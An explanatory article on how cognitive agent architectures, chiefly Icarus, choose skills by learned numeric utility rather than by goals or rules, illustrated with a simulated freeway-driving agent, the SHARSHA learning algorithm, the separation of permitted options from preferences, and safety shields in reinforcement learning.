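# Choosing Skills by Numeric Utility in Cognitive Agent Architectures, Compared with Goals and Rules

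## Agents, skills and the problem of choosing between them

A cognitive architecture is the fixed structure that stores and uses an artificial agent's knowledge. It consists of the memories that hold the agent's beliefs, goals and procedures, the format in which these are stored, and the processes that use and revise them. The agent can usually do more than one thing next, so the architecture needs a way to choose. Some architectures give each option a number and select the option with the highest. Others choose using a symbolic goal or a set of condition-action rules. The survey *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) treats all of these methods as action selection, which it describes as determining "what to do next".

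Langley, Laird and Rogers, in *Cognitive Architectures*, compare an agent's architecture to a computer's design, which stays the same whichever programs it runs, and to a building's foundation, roof and rooms, which stay while the furniture changes. An agent that learns to overtake more cautiously has likewise gained knowledge without changing its architecture. Designers can draw the boundary between architecture and knowledge in different places. For example, they can build the rule "run the option with the highest number" into the architecture, where learning cannot alter it, or leave the method of choice to knowledge that the agent may later revise.

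Most architectures run in a loop. On each pass, the agent reads its sensors, matches the readings against stored patterns, chooses an action and carries it out. The next pass starts from the new state of the world. In *Cognitive Architectures and General Intelligent Systems*, Langley separates the performance processes that run this loop from the learning processes that change long-term memory. According to Langley and colleagues, learning can improve choice mainly by revising either the conditions under which an option is allowed or the numbers that rank the allowed options.

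### Skills, permission and choice points

A skill is a reusable procedure, learned or hand-written, that an agent can run over several steps, such as overtaking a car. A primitive action, such as speeding up by two miles per hour, is the smallest thing the agent can do and takes a single step.

The usual formal version comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from numerical feedback. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define what they call an option by three components:

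- an initiation set, the states in which the option can start;
- a procedure that gives the probability of each action while the option runs;
- a termination condition that gives, for each state, the probability of stopping there.

Their example is opening a door. The option can start only where there is a door, its procedure is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends once the door is open. A primitive action also counts as an option, one that always lasts exactly one step, so a single mechanism can compare long skills with single actions.

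In *SoK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a skill for agents built on large language models as an applicability condition, a procedure, a termination condition and a callable interface, and they match the first three to the parts of an option. They distinguish skills from tools, such as web search, which are single operations with no decisions inside them, and from plans, which are one-off breakdowns of a task that the agent normally discards afterwards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) also includes applicability conditions in its definition, although these may now be descriptions in ordinary English.

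A skill is permitted when its conditions hold and the agent's program therefore allows it, but a permitted skill may still be a foolish choice. When more than one skill is permitted and the agent must select one, it has reached a choice point. Langley and colleagues describe most architectures as handling this in two steps, first working out which options are allowable and then selecting among them, often by a numeric score. In chess, for example, the rules determine which moves are legal, but a player needs some other way to pick a good one.

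The two steps are less distinct in practice than in theory. Jiang and colleagues point out that many implementations compute an applicability score between 0 and 1 and permit a skill only if its score passes a threshold. Lowering that threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 can therefore make another skill eligible, even though no one has rewritten a condition.

How often an agent faces a choice point depends on how it runs its skills. If it reconsiders on every pass of its loop, it may face one several times a second. If it runs each skill to the end, it faces one only when a skill finishes, so it may continue a lane change that has stopped being a good idea. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can do better than its own plan by interrupting options partway through. Skills can also contain other skills. Langley reports a package-delivery program for simulated city driving with eight primitive skills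 and 33 higher-level ones, in a hierarchy five levels deep. In such a hierarchy, the agent may have to choose whether to pass a car and then, one level down, on which side.

Andre and Russell's *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* presents a language in which the programmer constrains the agent's behaviour where the right course is known and leaves other choices to a learning algorithm.

### A car closing on a slower one

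*Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (Shapiro and Gervasio, 2003) describes a driving simulator with several hundred cars on a three-lane freeway that forms an endless loop, with no entrances or exits. One car learns, and its program runs on Icarus, an architecture whose early versions choose skills by expected reward. This car can sense its target speed, the six cars around it and their relative speeds, the distances ahead and behind, and whether a lane change is safe.

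Suppose this car is in the middle lane at its target speed of 66 miles per hour, and another car is 120 feet ahead, doing 58. The gap is shrinking by about 12 feet a second, so the cars will collide in about ten seconds if neither changes speed or lane. The program permits only four responses: cruise at the present speed, slow down, move left or move right.

A rule could make the choice immediately. "If the car ahead is slower and the left lane is clear, move left" takes one line, and anyone who reads it knows what the car will do and why. But the rule depends only on the two facts in its condition, so a motorcycle coming up fast in the left lane makes no difference unless the programmer included it in the condition. If a second rule, for moving right, matches at the same moment, the agent needs a third rule to rank the first two.

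A goal instead describes a state for the agent to bring about, for example "at target speed, with no slower car ahead in this lane", and the agent looks for a skill that leads there. Slowing down gives up the target speed, and cruising leaves the slower car ahead, but either lane change would achieve the goal. The goal therefore cuts four options to two, but it gives no reason to prefer left or right, because a goal of this sort either holds or does not. If there are trucks in both neighbouring lanes, only cruising and slowing down remain. Both fail the goal equally, although cruising ends in a collision in ten seconds. The designer has to add a second goal about keeping a safe distance, and then perhaps some way of deciding between the two goals.

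An agent that uses numeric utility computes a score for each permitted skill and runs the one with the highest score. If the scores are 11.8 for moving left, 10.2 for moving right, 8.0 for slowing down and 7.4 for cruising, the car moves left. Because every permitted skill gets a number, the agent can choose even when all the options are bad, and only an exact tie needs further treatment. However, a programmer or a learning process has to supply the numbers, and a reader learns much less from "11.8" than from the rule about the left lane.

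### Reward, value and utility

A score like 11.8 can come from several places. In reinforcement learning it comes from rewards. A reward is the number an agent receives at one time step. The value of a skill is the expected sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted, if the agent chooses that skill now. For a sequence of rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the discounted sum is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

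where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, calls an agent with γ = 0 "myopic", since only the next reward counts for it. As γ approaches 1 the distant rewards count for nearly as much as the near ones.

Suppose the freeway car earns more reward the closer it keeps to its target speed, and loses some for changing lanes. If it cruises, it gets 5 on the first step, but then has to brake and follow the slower car, getting 1 per step. If it moves left, it gets only 2 on the first step because of the deduction, then 4 per step because traffic in that lane moves at slightly off its target speed. This example counts only the first four steps and sets γ to 0.9.

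| Skill | Rewards | Discounted rewards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 | 7.44 |
| Move left | 2, 4, 4, 4 | 2 + 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.916 | 11.76 |

Cruising earns a first reward 3 higher than moving left does, but its value is more than 4 lower. An agent that compares values therefore moves left, although it would cruise if it compared only first rewards. With these rewards, the ranking by value reverses once the discount rate γ drops below about 0.54.

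The word "expected" in the definition covers uncertainty. If there is a one-in-four chance that traffic blocks the left lane and the last three rewards fall to zero, the value of moving left falls to 2 + 0.75 × 9.756, or about 9.3. Moving left is still the best choice, but by a smaller margin.

A value also depends on what the agent will do afterwards, which is easy to overlook. A policy is a complete mapping from situations to choices, and the table assumes a policy under which a car that cruises now stays behind the slower vehicle. Take instead a policy under which the car cruises for one step and then moves left, with the lane still open. The rewards for cruising become 5, 2, 4, 4, their discounted sum is 12.96, and cruising is now the better choice. Nothing about the skill of cruising has changed. Its value was never a property of the skill alone. (The procedure inside a single skill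 also goes by the name "policy" in much of the literature; Sutton and colleagues keep the unqualified word for the mapping that picks among skills.)

The absolute size of a value also carries little information. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an exercise to prove that, in a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward shifts every value by the same amount. At γ = 0.9, adding one point to every reward adds ten points to every value but doesn't change any choice, so a score of 11.8 is good or bad only compared with the other scores at the same choice point.

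Utility is the general word for any number by which an agent or a person compares options. Every value in the sense above is a utility, but many utilities are not discounted sums of reward. For example, the architecture ACT-R scores its rules by expected benefit minus expected cost, and *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* uses "utility" for an action's expected contribution to the current goal. The user's utility is what the person wants, expressed as a number, and the agent has no direct access to it. A passenger who gets carsick may mind a lane change far more than the reward's deduction for it reflects. The car can then calculate its values perfectly and still give that passenger a bad ride.

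### Architectures that mix the methods

Few working systems rely on rules, goals or numbers alone. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* finds that most architectures have more than one mechanism for selecting actions. It lists Soar and Prodigy, for example, as both checking whether an action's conditions fit the situation and learning an action's utility from past performance. Planning, or working out a sequence of steps before taking any of them, is common among the systems it covers, especially the symbolic ones, but very few rely on classical planning alone. Most systems that plan can also pick the best single action for the moment. Several robots also have fixed reactions, such as protection against collisions, that bypass the usual selection process.

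The freeway program is a mixture of this sort. Shapiro and Gervasio set it out as an ordered list that the agent works through from the top on every cycle. The first entry is a fixed reaction, which is to brake hard if a collision is imminent. The second covers a slower car ahead and contains the four-way choice that the agent makes by value. The third is a goal-driven routine for getting back to target speed. The fourth offers several responses to a faster car coming up behind. If nothing else applies, the car cruises.

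Calling the whole program "value-based" therefore leaves out most of what one needs to know about it, including which method prevails when two disagree and what information each one uses. The order of the list determines which method prevails. No value, however high, can outweigh the emergency brake, because the agent never compares the two. For the same reason, the target-speed routine has no influence while there is a slower car in front, except to the extent that the values take speed into account. The agent computes its values from features, which are measured quantities such as the time to impact and the distance to the car ahead. The simulated car has no sensor for a wet road or an ambulance siren, so neither can directly raise or lower a value.

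## How Icarus chooses a skill by expected reward

Icarus is an agent architecture with its own programming language, in which a programmer writes an agent's skills but leaves some choices open. The agent learns from experience how to make these choices. In the versions from 2001 to 2003, it made them based on expected reward. *Evolution of the Icarus Cognitive Architecture* (Choi and Langley, 2018) traces the architecture's development through several versions, including a later turn to goals.

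### The parts of a plan

An Icarus program consists of plans. A plan here is a reusable procedure, and therefore a skill, rather than a list of steps that the agent works out for one occasion. According to Shapiro and Gervasio, a plan has up to three parts. The objective describes what should be true, the requirements describe what must hold before the agent can act, and the means are alternative ways of achieving the objective. Each part can call other plans, so a program forms a hierarchy that ends in primitive actions and sensor readings.

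The interpreter, the part of Icarus that runs the program, checks the objective first. If the objective already holds, as when a car is at its target speed, the plan has succeeded. If the objective is false, the interpreter checks the requirements. If they hold, it goes on to the means, compares the estimated future reward of the alternatives, and chooses the alternative with the highest estimate.

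The interpreter chooses only among the entries in a skill's means, because any one of them will do and the program doesn't specify which. Every entry in the objective and the requirements has to hold, so the interpreter can work through those lists in order without choosing. To find where learning could change an agent's choices, a programmer therefore only has to look for means with more than one entry.

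### The freeway program, cycle by cycle

The top-level plan in the freeway program is called Drive. It has only an objective, which is the ordered list described earlier, from emergency braking down to cruising. Three of the five entries begin with "not" and require that the car does not need to brake for an emergency, does not have trouble ahead and does not have trouble behind. Each of these holds while the situation it names is absent. If the situation arises, the plan for dealing with it supplies an action, and the interpreter goes no further down the list on that cycle.

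Suppose the car is doing 60 miles per hour on an empty stretch of road and its target is 66. No collision is imminent and no slower car is ahead, so the first two entries hold. The third, getting to target speed, does not, so the car speeds up by two miles per hour. On the next cycle the interpreter starts again from the top, and the car speeds up to 64. Then another car, doing 58, pulls in 120 feet ahead. The second entry no longer holds, so on the following cycle the agent deals with the slower car and doesn't reach the entry about target speed. The agent keeps no record that it was accelerating and doesn't need one, because it checks the entries from the top on every cycle.

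Shapiro and Gervasio call this design extremely reactive. The interpreter finds a relevant action even if the world changes in a single time step from any state the program recognises to any other. In this respect Icarus resembles the universal plans that Marcel Schoppers proposed in 1987, which specify a response for every situation the agent might meet. Icarus adds features from ordinary programming languages, such as function calls, parameters and recursion. The drawback of this reactivity is that nothing commits the car to a course of action it has started, a problem that later versions of Icarus had to address.

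The freeway car makes its four-way choice in the plan Avoid-trouble-ahead. The plan's requirements test whether there is a slower car ahead in the same lane. They also measure the time to impact, the distance to the car ahead, the target speed minus the current speed, and the absolute value of that difference.

The plan then passes different measurements to different options. Cruising and slowing down both receive the time to impact and the distance. Cruising also receives the size of the speed difference, while slowing down receives the difference with its sign. The two lane changes receive only the size of the difference. The sign matters because slowing down brings a car that is 5 miles per hour over its target speed closer to the target, but takes a car that is 5 under further away. A formula given only the number 5 would have to score both cases the same.

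### From observations to a score

Icarus attaches to each plan an estimate of its value under the policy that the agent is learning. It computes the estimate as a linear function of the current observations:

V = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is an observation, such as the time to impact. Each w is a weight the agent learns, and every plan has its own weights.

The car from the earlier example is travelling at its target speed of 66 miles per hour, and a car 120 feet ahead is travelling at 58, so the time to impact is about 10 seconds. In the table below, t is the time to impact in seconds, d is the distance in feet, r is the target speed minus the current speed, and a is the absolute value of r. The weights are invented for illustration. The first column of scores is for this situation, the second is for the same situation with only the time to impact changed, and the third is for the same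 situation with only the target speed changed.

| Option | Invented formula | t = 10, target 66 | t = 41, target 66 | t = 10, target 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 1.4 + 0.3t + 0.025d − 0.2a | 7.4 | **16.7** | 5.0 |
| Slow down | 11 − 0.18t − 0.01d − 0.3r | 8.0 | 2.4 | **11.6** |
| Move left | 11.8 − 0.2a | **11.8** | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| Move right | 10.2 − 0.2a | 10.2 | 10.2 | 7.8 |

In the first case, the agent moves left. In the second, the car ahead is doing 64 instead of 58, so at the same distance an impact is about 41 seconds away. Cruising scores highest, and the agent stays in its lane because overtaking a slightly slower car isn't urgent. In the third, the target speed has dropped to 54. The car ahead is already going faster than that, so passing it would be pointless, and slowing down scores highest.

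With these weights, the agent changes lanes when the time to impact is below about 25 seconds and cruises when it is above. A programmer could have written that as a rule, but here the threshold depends on the other observations. If the car ahead is 200 feet away instead of 120, the agent changes lanes only when the time to impact is below 18 seconds. The programmer doesn't have to write a separate rule for 200 feet, but the 18-second threshold isn't visible in the program.

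Linear functions are quick to compute and need few weights, but they can only approximate a true value. In the formula for cruising, an extra second before impact adds 0.3 whether the impact is 10 seconds away or 10 minutes away. If no reward is higher than 5 and the discount rate is 0.9, no true value can be higher than 50, the sum of 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 and so on. But when the car ahead is 120 feet away and slower by less than about half a mile per hour, the formula gives more than 50. The agent would still make the right choice, since cruising is sensible behind a car going almost as fast, but the value would be far too high, which matters if the agent later learns from it.

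### How low-level skills get the information they need

A skill's score is accurate only if it is based on the right observations, and this creates a problem for low-level skills. Decelerating, for example, reduces the car's speed by two miles per hour. It needs no information to do that, and good programming practice is to give a procedure only the data it uses. But the value of decelerating depends heavily on the distance to the car in front. If programmers had to pass in every measurement that might affect the value, even the simplest action would need a long list of parameters it never used.

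Icarus solves this by passing measurements down automatically. When a plan measures something, every plan and action it calls, at any level below it, can use that measurement in its own estimate. For example, Avoid-trouble-ahead measures the distance to the car in front, and Icarus can use that distance to estimate the value of decelerating, an action several levels below. The programmer writes the code for decelerating as usual and can ignore this mechanism.

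Measurements pass down the hierarchy but not across it. Avoid-trouble-ahead measures the car in front and the agent's own speed, but nothing about the neighbouring lanes. The requirements of the lane-change plans can rule out an unsafe lane. If both lanes are safe, however, the printed plan's estimates for left and right don't account for differences in traffic between those lanes. With the invented weights, left always scores 1.6 higher than right, whether the left lane is empty or full of trucks travelling at 60. The learned weights can reflect only how well left and right have turned out on average. To do better, the programmer would have to add a measurement of the neighbouring traffic to the plan that makes the choice.

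### Learning the weights

Icarus learns its weights with an algorithm called SHARSHA, which extends a standard algorithm called SARSA. The name SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action, which are the five things the algorithm needs for one update. The agent is in a state, takes an action and receives a reward. It then finds itself in a new state and picks its next action. SARSA moves its estimate Q for the first state and action a little way towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action:

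Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The term in square brackets is the error, the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate. SARSA uses the action the agent takes next, even if a better one is available, so its estimates describe the agent's current policy.

SARSA does not account for skills that call other skills. In Icarus, when the car accelerates, Drive has called the plan for getting to target speed, and that plan has called the action of accelerating. These three form a calling stack. SHARSHA (state hierarchy, action, reward, state hierarchy, action) updates the estimate for every member of the stack, moving each towards the same target, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate of the next primitive action. Shapiro and Gervasio use the primitive action's estimate because it draws on the most information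 about the world, including the measurements inherited from all the plans that led to that action.

Suppose the car accelerates on one cycle and receives a reward of 1. On the next cycle it meets a slower car and brakes, so the stack is now Drive, Avoid-trouble-ahead and braking. The current estimate for braking in that situation is 5. With a discount rate of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5, or 5.5. The learning rate is 0.1, so each estimate moves a tenth of the way to 5.5. These numbers are again invented, and the table shows each estimate as a single stored number instead of a set of weights.

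| Member of the calling stack | Old estimate | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 4 | 1.5 | 4.15 |
| Get to target speed | 3 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| Accelerate | 2 | 3.5 | 2.35 |

SARSA would have changed only the estimate for accelerating. SHARSHA needs the higher estimates as well because a choice can come at any level of the hierarchy. When the car chooses between moving left and slowing down, it needs an estimate for each plan as a whole. Estimates within a stack move towards the same target, but they can differ because they depend on different amounts of information. The estimate for Drive covers every situation the car meets, while the estimate for accelerating covers only those in which it accelerates.

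With linear estimates, the agent adjusts weights instead of stored numbers. The usual rule changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times the observation it multiplies, so the size of the change depends on the scale of the observations. If the error is 3.5 and the distance is 120 feet, a learning rate of 0.1 would change the weight on distance by 42 in one step, although that weight never exceeded 0.025 in the driving example. A programmer therefore has to rescale the observations or use a much lower learning rate.

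Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, splits a task into a hierarchy of smaller tasks and adds up the values of the parts to get the value of the whole. SHARSHA instead keeps a separate estimate for each plan in the stack of all the future reward, including what comes after the plan has finished. This is simpler and lets an agent compare any two plans directly, but the agent has to learn about the same future separately at each level.

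SHARSHA is model-free, meaning the agent doesn't try to predict how traffic will respond to its actions. It also learns while it drives, from one unbroken run of experience, which suits a looping freeway where trips have no natural end.

Shapiro and Gervasio report that Shapiro's 2001 doctoral thesis proves SHARSHA's convergence properties "under a common set of Markov assumptions", but they do not list the assumptions. The basic Markov assumption is that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Proofs for SARSA usually also require the agent to keep trying every action and the learning rate to shrink at a suitable rate. The freeway car's observations may not meet the basic assumption. The car senses six surrounding cars, so if a car further ahead brakes, two situations that look the same to the agent can develop differently. Convergence also would not guarantee correct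 estimates. If the true value is not a linear function of the observations, some error remains however long the agent trains.

### Testing a flat program against a structured one

In *Using background knowledge to speed reinforcement learning in physical agents*, Shapiro, Langley and Shachter (2001) tested how much the hand-written program helps the agent learn. They describe an Icarus program as an approximately correct theory of how to behave, with options at various levels of detail. They ran two experiments in the driving simulator, one on the effect of giving the agent new distinctions about the state of the world and the other on the effect of the program's structure. Shapiro and Gervasio describe the second experiment in more detail.

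That experiment compared two Icarus agents with the same reward function. One had a flat program, the standard design in reinforcement learning, which offered every feasible action in every situation. The other had the structured freeway program, with its ordered list and its four-way choice. The agents differed in their programs, although Shapiro and Gervasio introduce the result as a comparison between SHARSHA and SARSA. A flat program has no real hierarchy, so updating the whole calling stack is much the same as updating a single action.

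The researchers expected the structured agent to learn faster than the flat one, because its program offers fewer options, but to end up earning less reward, because the program might rule out the best policy. For instance, the structured program does not let the car speed up when there is a slower car ahead, even if speeding up would get it into a gap in the next lane.

The structured agent learned about 100 times faster, so it would take roughly 1,000 steps to learn what took the flat agent 100,000. Surprisingly, it was still ahead of the flat agent after 250,000 iterations.

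After producing the learning curves, the researchers counted the state-action pairs in the two programs and found an explanation. A state-action pair is one action in one situation, and the agent has to learn how good each pair is. The flat program had over 20,000 pairs and the structured program had 24. If the agents had spread 250,000 iterations evenly, the structured agent would have tried each pair more than 10,000 times and the flat agent about 12 times. With a learning rate of 0.1, 12 updates move an estimate only 72% of the way to a fixed target, and here the targets move as other estimates change. Some driving situations also occur far more often than others, so the flat agent would have met many situations only once or twice.

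How surprising the result is therefore depends on how long the researchers let the agents learn. Shapiro, Langley and Shachter report that background knowledge improves "asymptotic performance", which strictly means the level an agent reaches after unlimited learning. If the flat program allows every policy that the structured program allows, the flat agent should do at least as well given enough time and good enough estimates. In their later paper, Shapiro and Gervasio claim only that the flat agent failed to find the better policy "in any reasonable period of time". This weaker claim is the one the experiment supports. It is also more useful to anyone building an agent, because an agent can't benefit from a policy it never finds.

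It is harder to judge how far the result extends to other agents, because it comes from one simulator and one program, written by programmers who knew the task well. They knew that a car should brake before a collision and that a slower car ahead matters more than being a little under the target speed, and they ordered the list accordingly. Another programmer, or the same one in a less familiar domain, might leave out an essential option. The agent could not learn to use that option, because it only learns values for options in its program. The experiment shows that a good program can speed up learning enormously, but not how often programmers will write one.

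The comparison also can't show that numbers choose better than rules, because both agents chose by expected reward and differed in how much choice they were left. With only 24 pairs in the structured program, a programmer could have fixed the preferred response in each situation by hand. A third car with such fixed responses would have shown how much of the structured agent's success came from learning, but Shapiro and Gervasio describe no such test. They take the speed-up as a sign that the separation hypothesis, the idea of encoding what is permitted separately from what is preferred, is workable.

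### The versions of 2003 to 2005

In the freeway experiments, the agent observed a reward signal on each time step. In the next versions of Icarus, the agent calculated its own reward. *A Value-Driven Architecture for Intelligent Behavior* describes a version with separate long-term memories for skills and for concepts, which define situations the agent can recognise. The agent works out which concepts apply, calculates an internal reward, nominates skills and selects among them.

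*Learning to Focus Reasoning in a Reactive Agent* (Asgharbeygi and Nejati, 2005) shows this method in code. Each concept has a list of what the agent must perceive, tests that must hold and a formula for reward. For example, the concept for having a lane line to the right applies if the line is between 0 and 10 units away. Skills also have reward formulas, so the agent can gain or lose reward from its decisions as well as its situation. On each cycle, the agent reads its sensors, infers which concepts are true, finds the skills whose conditions hold and runs the one with the highest utility. *An architecture for persistent reactive behavior* (Choi, Kaufman and colleagues, 2004) also describes running the applicable skill with the highest expected value.

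Asgharbeygi and Nejati point out that because the agent calculates reward internally, the reward depends on its beliefs about the world rather than the world itself. If the agent is penalized for being close to another car but does not infer that it is close, it registers no penalty. It may then learn that driving close to other cars is harmless.

These versions also had to address the earlier design's lack of commitment. An agent delivering two packages to opposite ends of a city might reconsider its choice on every cycle. If the deliveries have values of 6.0 and 5.9, a slight change in traffic can reverse their order and make the agent turn round. It may then turn round again and deliver neither package. Choi and colleagues tested their version on a package-delivery task in simulated city driving to see whether it could combine quick reactions with persistence.

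An agent can also persist with a skill for too long, and *A Value-Driven Architecture for Intelligent Behavior* describes a mechanism for abandoning skills with low expected reward. Suppose the car has begun to pass a truck when the traffic in the passing lane stops. The conditions for passing may still hold, so an agent that checked only those conditions would carry on. But the expected reward has fallen sharply, which gives the agent a reason to give up. The same architecture can repair a skill's conditions when they fail. Learning in this version can therefore change which skills the agent is allowed to run, whereas in the freeway experiments it changed only the scores.

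Asgharbeygi and Nejati used numeric values for a different purpose, to decide what the agent should think about. Working out which concepts are true can take longer than the agent has. In one of their tests, which used an abstract environment instead of a driving simulator, ten perceived objects produced 1,100 possible instances of two concepts, and only 18 of them were true. Their agent learned a value for each instance and checked the most valuable first until time ran out. The reward formulas in this work are best read as measures of how much attention something deserves. The formula for the lane line gives 0 when the line is 5 units away and rises towards 5 as the line gets very near or far. It would make little sense as a driving preference, because it would reward the car for drifting.

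Asgharbeygi and Nejati cut the time limit from 0.08 seconds to 0.005, averaging over 100 runs at each setting. The learning agent's error rose less than that of an agent that did not learn. But the method did badly when nearly half of all the instances were true and only two to six of them carried most of the reward. The agent always checked the instance with the highest value so far, so it spent its time on low-value instances it already knew were true. They then made it check a random untried instance some of the time. A probability of 0.4 worked best, improving performance by about 10% over always taking the highest value.

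They left extending the method to skill choice for future work, but an agent that always runs its highest-scoring skill can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the freeway car's first few moves to the right happen to go badly. Its estimate for moving right falls below its estimate for slowing down, so it slows down from then on. The low estimate may be wrong, but the car no longer moves right in that situation and gets no evidence to correct it.

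## Fixing what is permitted and tuning what is preferred

In the freeway program, the programmer decides how the car may respond to a slower car ahead, and the car learns which of those responses to choose. Shapiro and Langley proposed this division as a general way to build agents in *Separating Skills from Preference* (2002). Their claim, the separation hypothesis, is that it is effective to "encode legal alternatives separately from preferences over those alternatives", in Shapiro and Gervasio's wording.

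Game-playing programs already worked this way, using all-or-none rules for legal moves and a numeric function to rate positions. The planning system Prodigy also separates what is permitted from what is preferred, but it expresses preferences as rules, so the separation does not require numbers. The advantage of numbers is that a learning algorithm or a user can adjust them a little at a time.

### The argument for separation

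The case for the hypothesis rests on four premises:

- A programmer can write down in advance what the agent is permitted to do.
- Preferences among the permitted options vary from user to user.
- Changing only the preferences changes the agent's behaviour in useful ways.
- When the preferences are wrong, the agent's mistakes stay within the permitted bounds.

If all four hold, a manufacturer can check one driving program thoroughly, sell it to thousands of people and let each of them adjust how it drives, without rechecking it for each buyer.

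There is good evidence that preferences vary from person to person. In *Personalized Driving Route Recommendations*, Rogers and Langley asked people to rank routes through Palo Alto. Some would apparently drive much further for a route that was better in other respects, while others would give up almost any other advantage for a shorter one.

Specifying what is permitted is easy for some requirements and hard for others. A car should stop at red lights whoever is in it, but following distance is less clear. A passenger may consider 40 feet at motorway speed a matter of preference, while the passenger's insurer considers it unacceptable. The programmer has to decide whether to treat each such matter as a limit on what is permitted or as a preference, and the hypothesis includes no method for deciding.

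### One driving skill, four reward functions

Shapiro and Gervasio tested whether changing only the preferences is enough. They gave the freeway program to four agents that differed only in their reward functions, and each agent learned its own values with SHARSHA. Every other car followed a fixed table of responses. Each reward function was a weighted sum of a few features. In the table below, a plus means reward rises with the feature and a minus means it falls.

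| Driver | Features and signs | Idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | Difference from target speed (−) | Get to the airport on time |
| Safe | Time to impact ahead (+), time to impact behind (+) | Avoid collisions |
| Goldfish | Slowing down (−), speeding up (−), changing lanes (−) | Keep a fishbowl in the luggage upright |
| Reckless | Time to impact ahead (−), time to impact behind (−), difference from target speed (−) | Enjoy near misses at speed |

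The agents learned very different ways of driving. The safe driver kept the longest following distance, which makes sense because a driver close behind another car is penalised heavily if that car slows down. It also strayed furthest from its target speed, which its reward neither encouraged nor penalised. Shapiro and Gervasio infer that it readily changed speed to avoid possible collisions. The reckless driver sought out near misses. The goldfish driver made the fewest cutoffs (lane changes in front of a faster car).

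Surprisingly, the goldfish driver followed other cars more closely than any other driver except perhaps the airport driver, whose distance was similar. Shapiro and Gervasio call this a cruise control effect. A driver who avoids changing speed tends to creep up on the car in front. If the driver is going two miles per hour faster, for example, a gap of 120 feet shrinks to about 30 feet in half a minute.

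The experiment clearly shows that reward alone can change behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the changes are useful, because it compares the four drivers with one another and not with what any user wanted. A real goldfish owner would probably ask for a longer gap, since a car that follows closely is more likely to need its emergency brake. The designer could include time to impact in the reward, but would first have to notice the problem. Still, writing four short formulas is much faster than writing four driving programs.

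### Why the reckless driver could not hit the car ahead

The reckless driver earned more reward the closer it came to a collision, but it could not simply drive into the car in front. The emergency brake takes priority over any value, and the car may not speed up behind a slower one. Because reward affects behaviour only where the program leaves a choice, Shapiro and Gervasio conclude that designers can construct reward functions for Icarus agents without constraint.

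That conclusion is too strong, because the protection depends on the program's conditions being correct. In the simulator, the emergency brake instantly slows the car enough to avoid the one in front. No real brake does that, so a real car's test for an emergency would have to trigger earlier, by an amount that depends on speed and road surface. If the programmer set it to trigger too late, the car would crash regardless of its reward function.

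Lane changes have the same weakness. Suppose a lane counts as safe when no vehicle is within 50 feet, and a motorcycle is 60 feet back in the left lane, travelling 24 miles per hour faster than the car. The lane passes the test, although the motorcycle will cover that distance in under two seconds. The reckless driver's reward would even favour the move, since it is higher when the time to impact behind is short. The fourth premise therefore holds only in a qualified form, because mistakes in the preferences stay within the bounds the programmer wrote, and these may differ from what the programmer intended.

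Bounds can also be too tight. If the program rules out speeding up into a gap beside a slower car, no reward function can make the agent choose that option, even when it is the best response.

### Shields

Research on shielding has since tested the same division with formal proofs. A shield is a component that blocks any action that would break a stated safety requirement and otherwise leaves the agent to learn from reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) divide the task of driving much as Shapiro and Langley would. They include keeping to the correct lane, stopping at red lights and obeying the speed limit in the safety requirement. They leave the balance between arriving quickly and driving smoothly to learning, because it depends on the person in the car.

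Their method calculates what to permit instead of relying on a programmer's judgement about each skill:

1. The designer writes the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. An example is that once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds.
2. The designer also supplies a coarse model of how the environment can behave.
3. An algorithm treats the two as a game between the agent and its environment, in which the agent loses if it ever enters an unsafe state.
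4. The algorithm finds every state from which the agent can always avoid losing, and the shield permits only actions that keep the agent among those states.

If a car is heading for a cliff, a rule against being over the edge would apply too late, because the car has to start braking long before it gets there. The shield blocks any action that would leave the car unable to stop in time, so the programmer doesn't have to work out the braking point by hand.

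A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the agent's choice afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the replacement is the highest-scoring action that the shield allows. Icarus uses the same procedure, running the highest-scoring permitted skill.

Shields can make learning easier as well as safer. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that must cross a grid to a goal while an adversary tries to catch it. At every training step, the shield marks each action as allowed or not, assuming worst-case behavior from the adversary. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal because it did not have to learn by trial and error how to avoid capture.

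The guarantee is strongest when the requirement is that something must never happen. If the model is right, a shield can then block every unsafe policy and allow every safe one. But driving always carries some risk, so a shield that allowed none would prevent the car from driving at all.

Once the designer accepts some risk, the risks of steps that each look acceptable can add up to too much. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty.) The last step carries an unavoidable 10% risk of disaster. At each of the two earlier steps, the agent can take either a harmless action or one that adds another 10% risk. If the limit on total risk is 20%, the agent can take one of the risky actions, for a total of 1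 − 0.9², or 19%, but not both, for a total of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Whether a risky action is acceptable at the second step therefore depends on what the agent did at the first. The requirements of a freeway plan test only the present situation, so they could enforce this limit only if the programmer gave the agent a running tally of risk to measure.

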